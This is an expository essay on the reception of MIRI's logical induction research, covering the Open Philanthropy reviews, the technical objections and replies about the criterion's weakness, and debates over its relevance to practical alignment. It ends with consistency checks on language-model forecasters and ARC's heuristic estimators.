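MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reported that the funder had "updated favorably about our technical output". That is accurate, but technical quality is a separate question from usefulness for alignment. On usefulness, Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions "still leaves us skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". It now found the case much more robust for a narrower claim, that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety. It also said it would not generally make a comparable grant to any lab because of one such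 review. It did not say that logical induction had solved the problem of logical uncertainty or would help anyone align an AI system.

Lewis lost the bet, and Shulman had the $1,000 sent to MIRI. Lewis had made a second bet, with Ben Pace, who describes it in *Bet Payoff 1*. Lewis bet that within two years Open Philanthropy would report neither greater confidence in MIRI's impact nor a larger grant. He lost this bet too because of the 2017 grant, which came only four months after he and Pace made the bet. Pace thought that Lewis had trusted journals and leading figures in established fields, while he himself had trusted MIRI. He did not claim to have judged the mathematics better than Lewis had.

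Both bets were about what a funder would say, so they are weak evidence about the research itself. They do count against Lewis's suspicion that only MIRI's friends would admire the result. But the new evidence was one anonymous reviewer's opinion, and Open Philanthropy's grant page does not include the reviewer's reasons.

### Uptake since 2017

The work also reached academic audiences. Critch (2016) presented it to logicians at the University of Pennsylvania's *Logic and Computation Seminar* that November, and a speaker at Cambridge covered the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues and its implications for value alignment. In the summer of 2017, MIRI (2017) reported presenting the shorter paper at the 16th Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), where computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers meet.

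The conference version of the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues (pages 221 to 235 of the proceedings) leaves out the proofs and refers readers to the full version, which they released as a preprint. They also acknowledge a limitation that matters to philosophers. The way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", so there may be a more principled account of how one discovery should change confidence in another claim. In the paper's opening example, mathematicians felt more confident in the twin prime conjecture after Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. The criterion does not specify how much more confident they should have been.

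The result has kept its reputation among people who work on AI risk, but MIRI (2025) says technical research was its own main focus only until about 2022. Since then, it has mostly warned the public about superintelligence and worked on governance. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said, as a personal opinion, that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI (MIRI, 2025).

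Philosophers who work on the same problem have not treated it as solved. Wolfgang Schwarz, writing in 2026, thinks many of them have been answering the wrong question. Someone who loses at chess may have known every relevant fact about the position but failed to put them together. Schwarz argues that explaining this failure requires a model of how agents store and retrieve information, and how that affects their choices. Logical induction sets a standard for a reasoner's probabilities over time, and was never meant to model how people fail to use what they know.

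The June 2026 paper by Mercier and colleagues is a clearer sign of the limited uptake of logical induction, because it covers such a closely related subject. They cite recent philosophical work on logical omniscience and on Bayesian reasoners with limited computing power, but they do not cite logical induction, even to reject it. They conclude by suggesting two ways forward. One is to assign probabilities to "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that may contradict one another. The other, which is close to what Hacking proposed in 1967, is to require only that an agent who has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, can conclude B.

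## The view that the criterion is too weak to count as a solution

Some readers of the 2016 paper concluded that the logical induction criterion is too easy to meet. A market could price "1+1=2" at one cent for a million years and still meet it, as long as its prices were reasonable afterwards. The fullest version of this objection is a blog essay, *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. Tarn Fletcher linked to it on a forum for researchers in agent foundations, and several of them replied. Nostalgebraist then joined the discussion as IAFF User 240, explained that Fletcher had only posted the link, and gave his name as Rob.

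Rob's objection was that "the desiderata are too weak, not that they are not pragmatically achievable". He did not dispute the theorems or object that LIA is slow. The desideratum he mainly had in mind was the definition of exploitation, on which everything else in the paper rests.

### Every mistake goes away, but on no particular day

By that definition, exploitation depends on whether a trader can make an unlimited profit, not on how long the market takes to close the gap that the trader profits from. If one market corrects the price of "1+1=2" on day 31 and another on day 10¹⁰⁰, this trader exploits neither.

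The difficulty gets worse with infinitely many traders. Suppose trader k looks for one kind of mistake, and let eₖ(n) be the size of that mistake in the prices on day n. There are two ways in which all these mistakes might vanish.

- *Pointwise convergence*: for every k and every ε > 0, there is a day after which eₖ(n) stays below ε. This day may be different for each k.
- *Uniform convergence*: for every ε > 0, there is a single day after which eₖ(n) stays below ε for all k at once.

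For example, let the kth mistake, eₖ(n), be 1 before day k and 0 from then on. Every mistake eventually goes away, so the convergence is pointwise. But on any day n, all the mistakes numbered above n are still at full size, so the convergence is not uniform.

The theorems about logical inductors are pointwise in this sense. LIA resembles the example because trader k joins the firm only on day k, so on any given day infinitely many traders have yet to affect the prices. To know whether a certain kind of mistake has disappeared by day n, one would have to know where the relevant trader is in the list, and the criterion doesn't refer to a list. Rob concluded that "this framework just isn't built for uniform convergence".

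He illustrated the point with a small change to LIA, in which the program stops adding traders once it reaches number 3↑↑↑3, the tower of more than seven trillion 3s that MIRI used in the Benford test. The altered program protects against only a finite list of traders, so it loses the guarantees in the paper. But until the day when the next trader would have joined, both programs run the same traders and print the same prices, so nobody will live to see a difference. Since the altered program does not meet the criterion, meeting it cannot be the reason LIA's prices are any good within a human lifetime. If they are, the reason must be the way LIA combines its traders and the order in which it tries them.

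### Newton's method and a list of fractions

Supporters of logical induction often reply that theory comes first and efficient methods follow. Rob agreed that this happens, but thought that whether it does depends on what kind of convergence the theory establishes. He compared two ways of finding a root of an equation.

One way to find a root is Newton's method, which uses the slope of a curve to improve a guess. To solve x² = 2 from a first guess of 1.5, it gives 1.41667 and then 1.414216, which is right to five decimal places. Another is to list all the fractions in an arbitrary order, try one at each step and remember the best so far. This also converges, because some fractions are as close to the root as anyone likes and the list eventually reaches each of them. A theorem establishing only convergence would hold for both methods. Rob described the second as satisfying "your technical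 criteria but not the intuitions behind them", and he thought that LIA's list of all polynomial-time traders was uncomfortably like it. The essay likens LIA to "an author-bot which generates all possible character strings in some arbitrary order".

### Why no program can say how long to wait

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the criterion cannot be repaired by adding a general deadline. Suppose a function f takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day such that, if φ is a theorem, the inductor gives it a probability above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε). Then no program can compute f.

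The proof is by contradiction. If a program could compute f, it could also decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side.

1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "theorem".
2. Look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If such a pair turns up, φ has missed its deadline, so answer "not a theorem".

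If φ is a theorem, it never misses a deadline, so the second search finds nothing and the first one succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, the first search finds nothing, but non-dogmatism implies that the price of φ has a limit below a dollar. For some b, the price therefore stays under 1 − 1/b from some day on, and the second search succeeds. The procedure always stops and correctly decides whether φ is a theorem, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every sentence of a theory that can describe computations.

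The proof uses very little that is specific to logical induction. It needs only that a program can compute the prices, that the prices of theorems go to a dollar, and that the prices of other sentences do not. Every rival method with those features has the same defect. For example, a program that gives every sentence 50 per cent until it finds a proof or a disproof has it, because no computable function of a theorem bounds the length of its shortest proof. The result rules out a deadline for all theorems at once, but it leaves open whether there could be useful deadlines for narrower classes of sentences, such as claims about programs known to stop within a certain time.

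Alex Mennen, who took part in the discussion of the essay, thought that the result should still worry people. Computer scientists who find a slow algorithm for a problem can hope that somebody will speed it up, but they have much less reason to hope if they already know that no fast algorithm exists. In Mennen's view, logical induction is in roughly that position, "but lifted from efficiency all the way up to computability".

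Mennen made a related argument that no general method can determine how long to run a logical inductor before its prices are near their final values. Suppose that a program could compute how long to run one to learn the eventual probability of any sentence to within 0.4. Then we could compute the set of sentences whose estimates are above one half. This set would contain all the theorems, since their eventual probability is 1, and none of the sentences that the axioms refute. But logicians have proved that no computable set separates the theorems from the refutable sentences, so no such program exists.

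Mennen acknowledged that Garrabrant and colleagues have a partial answer. Most of their theorems concern probabilities that are reasonable before they reach their limits, such as the 10 per cent for a distant digit of pi. But in each of these theorems the pattern holds only eventually, in the same sense as before. Mennen expected that efficient approximations might make each day's computation quick enough, but that nobody would be able to run enough days.

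### An existence proof as a first step

The main defence came from Vanessa Kosoy, who had written a paper on a similar method for forecasting ordinary sequences of observations and cared more about that use than about formal logic. Kosoy thought it unhelpful to object that the results are asymptotic, because the same is true of "half of theoretical computer science". Logical induction was an existence proof showing that certain properties can be had together, and was never meant to be a practical algorithm.

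Kosoy also argued that no reasoner can be expected to converge uniformly. If one hypothesis says that a sequence is all 1s, and another says that it is 1s up to the billionth place and 0s after that, no reasoner can tell them apart before the billionth symbol. How fast an ordinary Bayesian learns also depends on how probable it considered the truth to begin with, and people take longer to notice a complicated pattern than a simple one. Hundreds of papers cite Blackwell and Dubins's paper on how the opinions of different Bayesians merge as evidence comes in, though it gives no rates of convergence either.

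Kosoy saw two differences between LIA and the list of fractions. It is trivial that some method converges on a root, but it was not at all obvious that any method could do what LIA does. The list also seemed contrived to Kosoy in a way that LIA did not, though Kosoy admitted that this was a matter of taste. The first point is a good one, since MIRI's researchers had doubted that their two partial solutions could be combined.

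But Kosoy agreed that, in a relevant sense, freedom from exploitation is "too weak" by itself. The proof was a necessary step towards stronger properties, and Kosoy expected LIA to have some of these that nobody had yet stated.

By then the disagreement had narrowed to the order of the traders. Rob brought up a method from statistics called structural risk minimisation, which can be used to fit a curve to a few data points when one doesn't know how complicated the curve should be. The method sorts the candidates into classes, starting with straight lines, then parabolas, then cubics, and moves to a more complicated class only if the better fit outweighs the greater risk of fitting noise. Any order would do just as well with unlimited data, but with limited data the method depends on a good one. Kosoy answered that the traders could have a sensible order too, with short programs first, since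 simple patterns tend to matter more. Rob said he would be interested to see what followed from that. The paper's theorems, as they stand, have to hold even for an order that starts with a trillion useless traders, so they cannot guarantee anything that depends on a good order.

### A limit on profits

Another participant, who used logical induction in research, suggested that one could reasonably demand a separate limit for each trader on the total it will ever make. Demanding that no trader make a large profit after some day would be too strong. Take three consecutive digits of pi so far out that nobody can compute them. There are 1,000 possibilities, and a sensible market prices each at about a tenth of a cent. Some trader has the right answer written into its program, so it multiplies its stake by 1,000 even though the market's prices were reasonable.

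LIA has such a limit, although the paper does not state it as a theorem. It follows from two inequalities in the proof that LIA works. Take any day and any world that is consistent with the proofs so far. Let F be the firm's net worth in that world, and let G be the net worth of trader k with a budget of b dollars. MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below a dollar, so

F < 1.

The firm holds a fraction 2^(−k−b) of this trader's results, and everyone else in the firm together can lose at most $2, so

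F ≥ 2^(−k−b) × G − 2.

Put together, these give

G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

Trader number 7 with a budget of $3 can therefore never be more than $3 × 1,024 = $3,072 ahead. Kosoy derived the same kind of bound for the forecasting method and compared it to the guarantees in online learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers bound how many mistakes a program makes but not when it makes them.

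The trader behind provability induction, which buys one cheap theorem at a time and waits for its proof, illustrates what such a limit is worth. Suppose it buys a full share whenever the price is 90 cents or less, so that each share earns at least 10 cents. A budget of $1 is enough for it, and if it is number 7 on the list, it can make at most $768. It can therefore ever profit from an LIA pricing error of this size fewer than 7,680 times.

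The limit doesn't restrict when these occasions happen. They could fall on the first 7,680 days after the trader joins, or there could be one every million years. The count also leaves out every mistake LIA makes while the trader is waiting for a proof, which can take any length of time. The limit would cover nearly all the mistakes on this list of theorems if each proof came the next day, but it may miss most of them if the proofs take longer and longer.

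The limits also grow very quickly down the list of traders. For trader number 1,000 with a budget of $1, the limit in dollars has 302 digits. This is largely because LIA's weights halve with every place on the list. There are about a million strings of 20 bits, so even a 20-bit program could be a million places down, with a limit of more than 300,000 digits. Kosoy suggested weights that halve with every extra bit in a trader's program instead. As long as the weights still add up to no more than 1, the same calculation gives the 20-bit program a limit of about $6.3 million.

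Rob was not persuaded. He replied that the researchers had chosen to define good reasoning in terms of efficient traders and unlimited profits, so if this framework puts the natural stronger result out of reach, that counts against the framework. The profit limit partly supports his objection, because it is a property of LIA and not of the criterion. Suppose a market priced "1+1=2" at one cent for the first million days and used LIA's prices after that. A trader could make 99 cents a day over that period, far above any limit that the formula sets for a trader near the top of the list, yet the market would still be a logical inductor. Kosoy's comparison with Bayesian learning therefore suits the algorithm better than the criterion. The starting probability that a Bayesian gives to the truth limits the Bayesian's total loss, and LIA's weights play a similar role, but the criterion contains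 no weights.

Garrabrant and colleagues left the question of speed open. They expected a trade-off between the time a logical inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days the prices need to get close to their limits, and they suggested measuring it in future work. They could not state LIA's running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and searches through the fractions. Kosoy conjectured that, for ordinary forecasting, the sum of all the errors over time has a bound that depends on the weight of the correct hypothesis.

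### Reasoners that know the answers in advance

The criterion is also lenient because it is always defined relative to one particular deductive process, and a reasoner can satisfy it by having that process built in.

Suppose that the language contains symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, ... about which the axioms are silent, and that the deductive process reveals the truth value of one symbol each day. In one possible process all the symbols are true, and in another they are all false. A program could run LIA with the first process built in and ignore what it is actually shown. If the symbols are in fact true, this program is a logical inductor. If they are false, it keeps pricing each new symbol at nearly a dollar, and a trader who sells it one share a day makes unlimited profits. The program learns nothing in either case, so it meets the criterion in the first case only by luck.

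A researcher who commented on a later introduction to the subject thought that the 2016 paper had made a mistake here. In this researcher's view, logical induction is interesting only because it is universal, so the definition should have required a single method that satisfies the criterion for every deductive process. LIA already does this, and its prices on day n depend only on what the process has listed by then, so the stricter definition would not require a new algorithm. The change hardly matters for pure mathematics, because the theorems of Peano arithmetic are the same for everybody, but it matters for anyone who wants to use a logical inductor to learn from observations.

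The criterion also excludes some reasoners that are never wrong. Suppose a program knows in advance which symbols are true, and from the first day prices every true sentence at a dollar and every false one at zero. On day n, a trader looks at tomorrow's symbol and its negation and takes n shares of whichever is free. These shares will be worthless tomorrow, so the trader never makes any money. But today they are still worth n dollars in some world consistent with everything the process has listed. The trader risks nothing and its possible gains have no limit, so it exploits the program by the paper's definition.

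A researcher who writes as Diffractor found more generally that no fixed set of probabilities can meet the criterion. Suppose that the axioms never settle the symbols. The first m symbols could turn out in 2ᵐ ways. If the prices are coherent, the descriptions of these outcomes have prices that add up to a dollar, so at least one costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars. A trader can work through the descriptions for every m. Each day it sells its last description for what it cost and spends a dollar on a new one, so it never has more than a dollar at stake. When it reaches a description of ten symbols that costs at most 1/1,024 of a dollar, it holds at least 1,024 shares, all of which might pay out. Longer descriptions can be cheaper still, so its possible gains have no limit. If the fixed prices are not coherent, a simpler trader can profit from the inconsistency.

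One such fixed set is P∞, the final probabilities of a logical inductor. A market that announced these probabilities from the first day would fail the criterion, even though the inductor that converges to them satisfies it. No program can do this, since P∞ is uncomputable, and the paper requires markets to be computable. But Diffractor took the result as a sign that the criterion is too strong, and that it restricts how prices approach their limits more than it needs to.

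Diffractor proposed two ways to relax it. One was to count a trader's gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with a probability above zero. The other was to require that the trader's wealth in some world grow towards infinity, not just reach ever higher peaks. A reply to the post sketched an argument that the second change would not help, because a trader could spread a dollar over an endless series of ever less probable combinations and keep all its shares.

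The researcher who wanted a universal definition also reported unpublished work on a weaker criterion, and credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof. Under this criterion a trader has to actually make the money, and some fixed sets of probabilities pass. The researcher recalled that the two criteria are equivalent for methods that must handle every deductive process, perhaps with some technical conditions. If that is right, the choice between them makes no difference to LIA or to anything that could replace it. Asked later, the researcher said the proof had not been written up.

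The theorems still hold, but these results weaken the comparison with the Dutch book argument, on which supporters of the criterion rely. The criterion excludes a forecaster who is never wrong and admits a program that ignores its evidence, so it is unlikely to be the final definition of good reasoning about mathematics.

### Was there a problem to solve?

In the comments on Aaronson's post, Matt Leifer objected that logical omniscience is no problem if people need only refuse bets that they *believe* are sure to lose. He also gave a more modest account of what the 2016 paper achieved. In his view, nothing obliges every rational person to reason inductively, and subjective Bayesians can only identify the beliefs that commit a person to it. For example, someone who thinks the order of a series of observations is irrelevant is committed to learning from frequencies. Leifer read the paper as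 also describing beliefs of this kind, ones that would commit a person to inductive reasoning about mathematics.

A commenter called Corey replied that the problem arises even without bets. Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from a few assumptions about how degrees of plausibility should behave if they are to extend the ordinary logic of true and false, and those laws require logical omniscience. Another commenter did not find this conclusive, because the theorem assumes that degrees of plausibility are real numbers.

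Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, gave a better answer. Mathematics has a common standard for judging beliefs, because the axioms determine which sentences can be proved and which can be refuted. A method of forming beliefs can do well or badly by that standard, whatever the person using it thinks. By contrast, two people who start with different opinions about the weather may have no neutral way to decide whose starting point was better.

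Rob makes the same objection to logical induction that Benson-Tilsen made earlier to Leifer's rule, that it demands too little of a reasoner. On any one day, the criterion also allows a probability of 50 per cent for "this distant digit of pi is a 7". It does forbid giving 50 per cent to digit after digit for ever, if the digits are as unpredictable as they seem. This is a real constraint on a method, and Leifer's rule has nothing like it, but the constraint doesn't help someone who wants to know what to believe today about a single digit.

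## The dispute over relevance to practical alignment

Other critics accepted the theorems about logical inductors but doubted that they would help anyone make a real AI system behave as intended. Engineers build the leading systems by training neural networks. They give a network a vast number of examples and adjust billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well. Nobody writes down how the network should reason, and it contains nothing that obviously corresponds to a logical inductor's traders or prices. A theory of ideal reasoning could therefore be correct without being useful to these engineers.

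### Twelve reviewers and an unwritten result

Before making its $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy consulted experts on the question. It asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. One was a paper about a theorem-proving program that reasons about its own proofs, and another was an unfinished draft by Kosoy. *Uniform Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* dealt with the two halves of logical uncertainty that MIRI had struggled to combine. The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

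Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four written works, two advisers to each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. These eight did not see logical induction, because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential at the time. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and both wrote reviews. Christiano was therefore the only one of the 12 advisers and academics to assess the result that MIRI thought more impressive than its older work.

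The reviewers found the written work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the theorem-proving paper, which one of them admired. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was "especially unlikely to be useful" if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

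Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who donated to MIRI that year, thought the comparison with a student was unfair. He argued that much of MIRI's work lay in finding a technical framing for a vague problem, and that once this is done, the solution may not be hard. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had considered the framing too. One of them could not see why the properties in *Uniform Coherence* were the right ones, or why anyone should care about lists in which each sentence implies the next. Logical induction partly addresses that objection, because the same properties follow from a single condition about bets.

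It does not address the advisers' point about deep learning. Ten of the 20 years have passed, and the most capable AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks. Open Philanthropy's larger grant in 2017 reflected a better opinion of MIRI's technical work, but not a change in this judgement.

### Dewey's argument

Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda during the review. In 2017 he published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of the agenda that includes logical uncertainty. He began by reconstructing the case for it, because he had found it hard to get a crisp version from MIRI:

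1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and with many plausible systems people will at some point lose the ability to intervene.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to be catastrophic.
4. Designers therefore need to understand deeply what they are doing, and should start with such an account.

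Dewey agreed that the effects would be enormous and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also shared MIRI's dissatisfaction with existing theories such as Solomonoff induction. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce an account that fits the systems people build.

Dewey's first reason was that he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its faults. Solomonoff induction had been available for decades, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose actions, for more than ten years. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

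He also expected it to be hard to translate between the theory and a trained network. A network that predicts its next input might be an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but knowing this could be useless for understanding how the network works or when it will fail. Any approximation that is practical to run might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

Dewey then considered why so few AI researchers supported this work. They might have failed to appreciate it because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar way. He took this possibility seriously because he thought MIRI's decision theory was a real advance that most philosophers had overlooked. But the reviewers had described MIRI's papers accurately, and academics had taken an interest in other topics MIRI had raised, such as how to build systems that let people correct them. He concluded that the lack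 of support was at least some evidence against the research.

Finally, he thought it would be better to train a system to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea that owed much to Christiano. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. This approach suited existing machine learning, and it did not require anyone to foresee and formally solve every problem of reasoning.

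Dewey put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 per cent if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he expected more than that. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of the work, because few others would, and thought MIRI was already about the right size.

The argument about precedent bears on logical induction because Garrabrant and colleagues hoped it would lead to practical methods, as they believed Solomonoff's theory had. But they only point out that ensemble methods resemble Solomonoff's. They give no example of an engineer who got the idea from him, and the resemblance does not show that the theory led to the practice.

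### Ideals that engineers can approximate

Garrabrant and colleagues never intended anyone to run a logical inductor for practical purposes. They expect any practical system that reasons about programs, or about its own beliefs and effects, to rely on heuristics. They think logical induction is still useful because scientists will find it easier to make such a system reliable if they can relate its heuristics to an algorithm known to behave well in principle.

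They cite the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and generate similar data. Its inventors used Bayesian inference to derive the quantity it maximises in training, so researchers can say what the network approximates and where the approximation is loose. This example partly answers Dewey's objection, since a theory of ideal reasoning did inform the design of a neural network. But the designers started from the theory, whereas nobody has derived the training of a large language model from logical induction in this way.

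Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, gave a similar defence. He agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He said MIRI studied sentences of logic because mathematicians already had good tools for them, which made them the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work out everything it wants to know. When a reviewer objected that real agents would use heuristics, Soares replied that heuristics which approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either.

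One of the advisers who reviewed *Uniform Coherence* made two objections that apply equally to logical induction. The adviser thought that a system could miss many patterns and still be perfectly safe if its uncertainty was well calibrated, while a system with MIRI's guarantees could be dangerous with finite computing resources, because the guarantees allow it to treat something false as certain as long as it corrects this later. The adviser also wanted to know whether a given system behaves reasonably now, and pointed to research on Q-learning, a method by which a program learns the value of each possible action. Q-learning tends to overestimate these values, since the action with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high by chance. Researchers found a correction that improved the performance of real systems.

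Soares thought this was good research, but that machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI's help. He traced the disagreement to two questions. The first was how hard it would be to align AI systems smarter than people without a principled understanding of how they reason. Soares thought it would be much harder than the advisers did. The second was whether basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first, and he was more hopeful than they were. Developers have kept to deep learning since 2016, which supports the advisers' view on the second question but does not settle the first. If Soares was right about the first, the success of deep learning is bad for alignment.

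Before the review, Soares predicted how Open Philanthropy's advisers would rate the importance of *Uniform Coherence* for AI risk, giving 45 per cent to "bad", 35 per cent to "meh" and 20 per cent to "good". MIRI also said beforehand that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their unenthusiastic response was weak evidence against the research, but MIRI also had no quick way to show outsiders that it was good.

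In a discussion of Dewey's post, Soares explained that he expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once, and that MIRI was not working on logical uncertainty to prevent any specific one. He compared early design mistakes to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the 1970s that still causes security holes.

Another participant offered an analogy from software in which many processes share data. Engineers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for access will eventually get it". Such a requirement describes only one aspect of the program, but it helps them design and check that aspect. The example also shows that a guarantee about what happens "eventually" can be useful in engineering. Engineers can often prove that their program meets such a requirement, but nobody has a way to prove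 that a trained network meets the logical induction criterion.

Christiano thought that logical inductors themselves have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. For example, a trader could predict well for years, gain great influence over the prices, and then go badly wrong in a new situation. The market would eventually correct this, but the mistake might already have done its damage. An engineer who built a perfect approximation of a logical inductor would still have to solve this problem. Christiano saw one advantage in the similarity, since a solution might work for both.

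### Becoming less confused

By 2018, MIRI was describing the purpose of such work as "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update: our new research directions*, defined this roughly as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, he recalled being puzzled at ten that eight plus infinity is still infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but by 20 he no longer was, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Soares believed that people were similarly confused about concepts such as "optimisation", and that they could not safely direct a powerful AI system while confused about what directing it meant.

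On this view, the test of logical induction is whether people now think more clearly. Soares claimed only that logical inductors offer "at least a clue", not a full answer, about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, which matters because AI systems may reason in the same way. He also admitted that the evidence for deconfusion consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with few demonstrations of what the new understanding allowed people to do. The defence is therefore hard to refute and hard for an outsider to confirm.

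Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had suggested a more concrete standard in an email that Soares published with the reviews. Yudkowsky expected any technique people could adapt for a safe AI to have a very simple core, and he expected that the complicated parts of a solution would not carry over. The core of logical induction is that a trader can find and profit from a mistake in a set of probabilities without knowing which claims are true.

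### A program that runs

The full algorithm has not carried over to practical work. LIA finds its prices by brute force, which quickly becomes infeasible. Suppose that on day 20 the firm trades in ten sentences. LIA has to find prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻²⁰ dollars, about a millionth of a dollar, in any world. If it searches in steps of a millionth of a dollar, it has about 10⁶⁰ combinations of prices to try, and it may have to check each one in 1,024 worlds.

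People can still run toy versions. *Logical induction in Python*, a Python package on PyPI, is a direct implementation that accompanies a guide for software engineers, and its programmer put simplicity before efficiency. At each step the user supplies an observation and a trading algorithm, so the package guards only against traders the user has written, whereas LIA goes through every polynomial-time strategy.

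In an example included with the package, the program makes two updates. After the first, it assigns probability 1 to "the sky is blue" and 0 to "the sky is blue or the sky is green", which is incoherent because the first claim implies the second. After the second update, the two probabilities are reversed. The output illustrates how little the theory guarantees about short runs. It does not show that the program is faulty, since a logical inductor may make such mistakes early on. There is no sign that anyone has used a logical inductor, or a close approximation of one, in a working AI system.

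### Betting against language models

Yudkowsky's standard also allows that the simple core could be useful without the rest. Researchers who test language models look for contradictions that a bettor could exploit. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) studied how people could evaluate a model that is better than they are. People can check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, even if they cannot tell whether the answers are right. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposite valuations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted bail only after they had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

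*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such contradictions in money. It treats a model's forecasts as the prices of an automated market maker. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q receives ln(q) − ln(p) dollars if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it is false, with negative amounts being losses. The score for a set of related forecasts is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee.

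Say a model gives a claim 50 per cent and its negation 60 per cent. A trader can move the first price down to about 45 cents and the second down to about 55. It then gains about one cent whether the claim is true or false. In general, if the model gives the claim a probability of a and its negation a probability of b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. If a model gives each of the two main American parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the presidency, and no one else can win, the profit is about 4 cents. An error of the same size yields a larger profit when the forecasts are near certainty. Forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent miss a total of 100 by ten points, as do forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent, but they earn the trader nearly 6 cents.

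Paleka and colleagues used ten kinds of check. One requires that a claim is never more probable than something it implies, and another that the probability of "A and B" equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. A set of forecasts failed if someone could bet against it for a guaranteed profit of a cent or more. They tested forecasters built on eight language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of them on 5,000 sets of questions. The questions were about events that had happened after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could also measure accuracy.

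More consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 on some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but weak on others. This could help people oversee AI systems, because they can spot a contradiction immediately but may have to wait years to learn whether a forecast was right. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that will not be settled until 2028.

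They then tried to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, queries a model on several related questions, calculates how a trader would exploit the answers, and adjusts the forecasts accordingly. The forecasts became more consistent on the kinds of check the program had used, but not on other kinds, and they did not become more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy therefore probably arises because more capable models are better at both, not because consistency produces accuracy.

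These tests resemble logical induction but do not depend on it. The scoring method comes from work on prediction markets, and the idea of a sure profit goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti. Paleka and colleagues also measure contradictions at a single moment, which the logical induction criterion does not constrain.

ArbitrageForecaster's failure shows that the tests left out two parts of logical induction. LIA has to withstand every efficient trader, so removing one kind of mistake cannot leave another kind in place forever. It also learns from proofs. ArbitrageForecaster used only a few kinds of trade and received no new facts, and a forecaster can be perfectly consistent while being wrong about everything. It is an open question whether a system that is practical to run could add the missing parts.

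### Estimates with reasons

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on a related problem. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), he, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked for a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it, none of which need be a proof, and returns a reasonable estimate. Its default is to treat two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows a connection, so that the average of their product is the product of their averages:

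E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

For example, about one number in 13.8 near a million is prime. If n and n + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about 0.5 per cent of the time. But n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd, which doubles the estimate to about 1 per cent. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 0.8 per cent. These steps don't prove anything about twin primes, but each has a reason and can be revised in light of a later argument.

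ARC wants to apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks. One could estimate how often a network produces a harmful output by tracking averages through its layers and correcting them wherever there is an argument that two parts of the network vary together. Such an estimate might be the only warning of behaviour so rare that testing would almost never reveal it.

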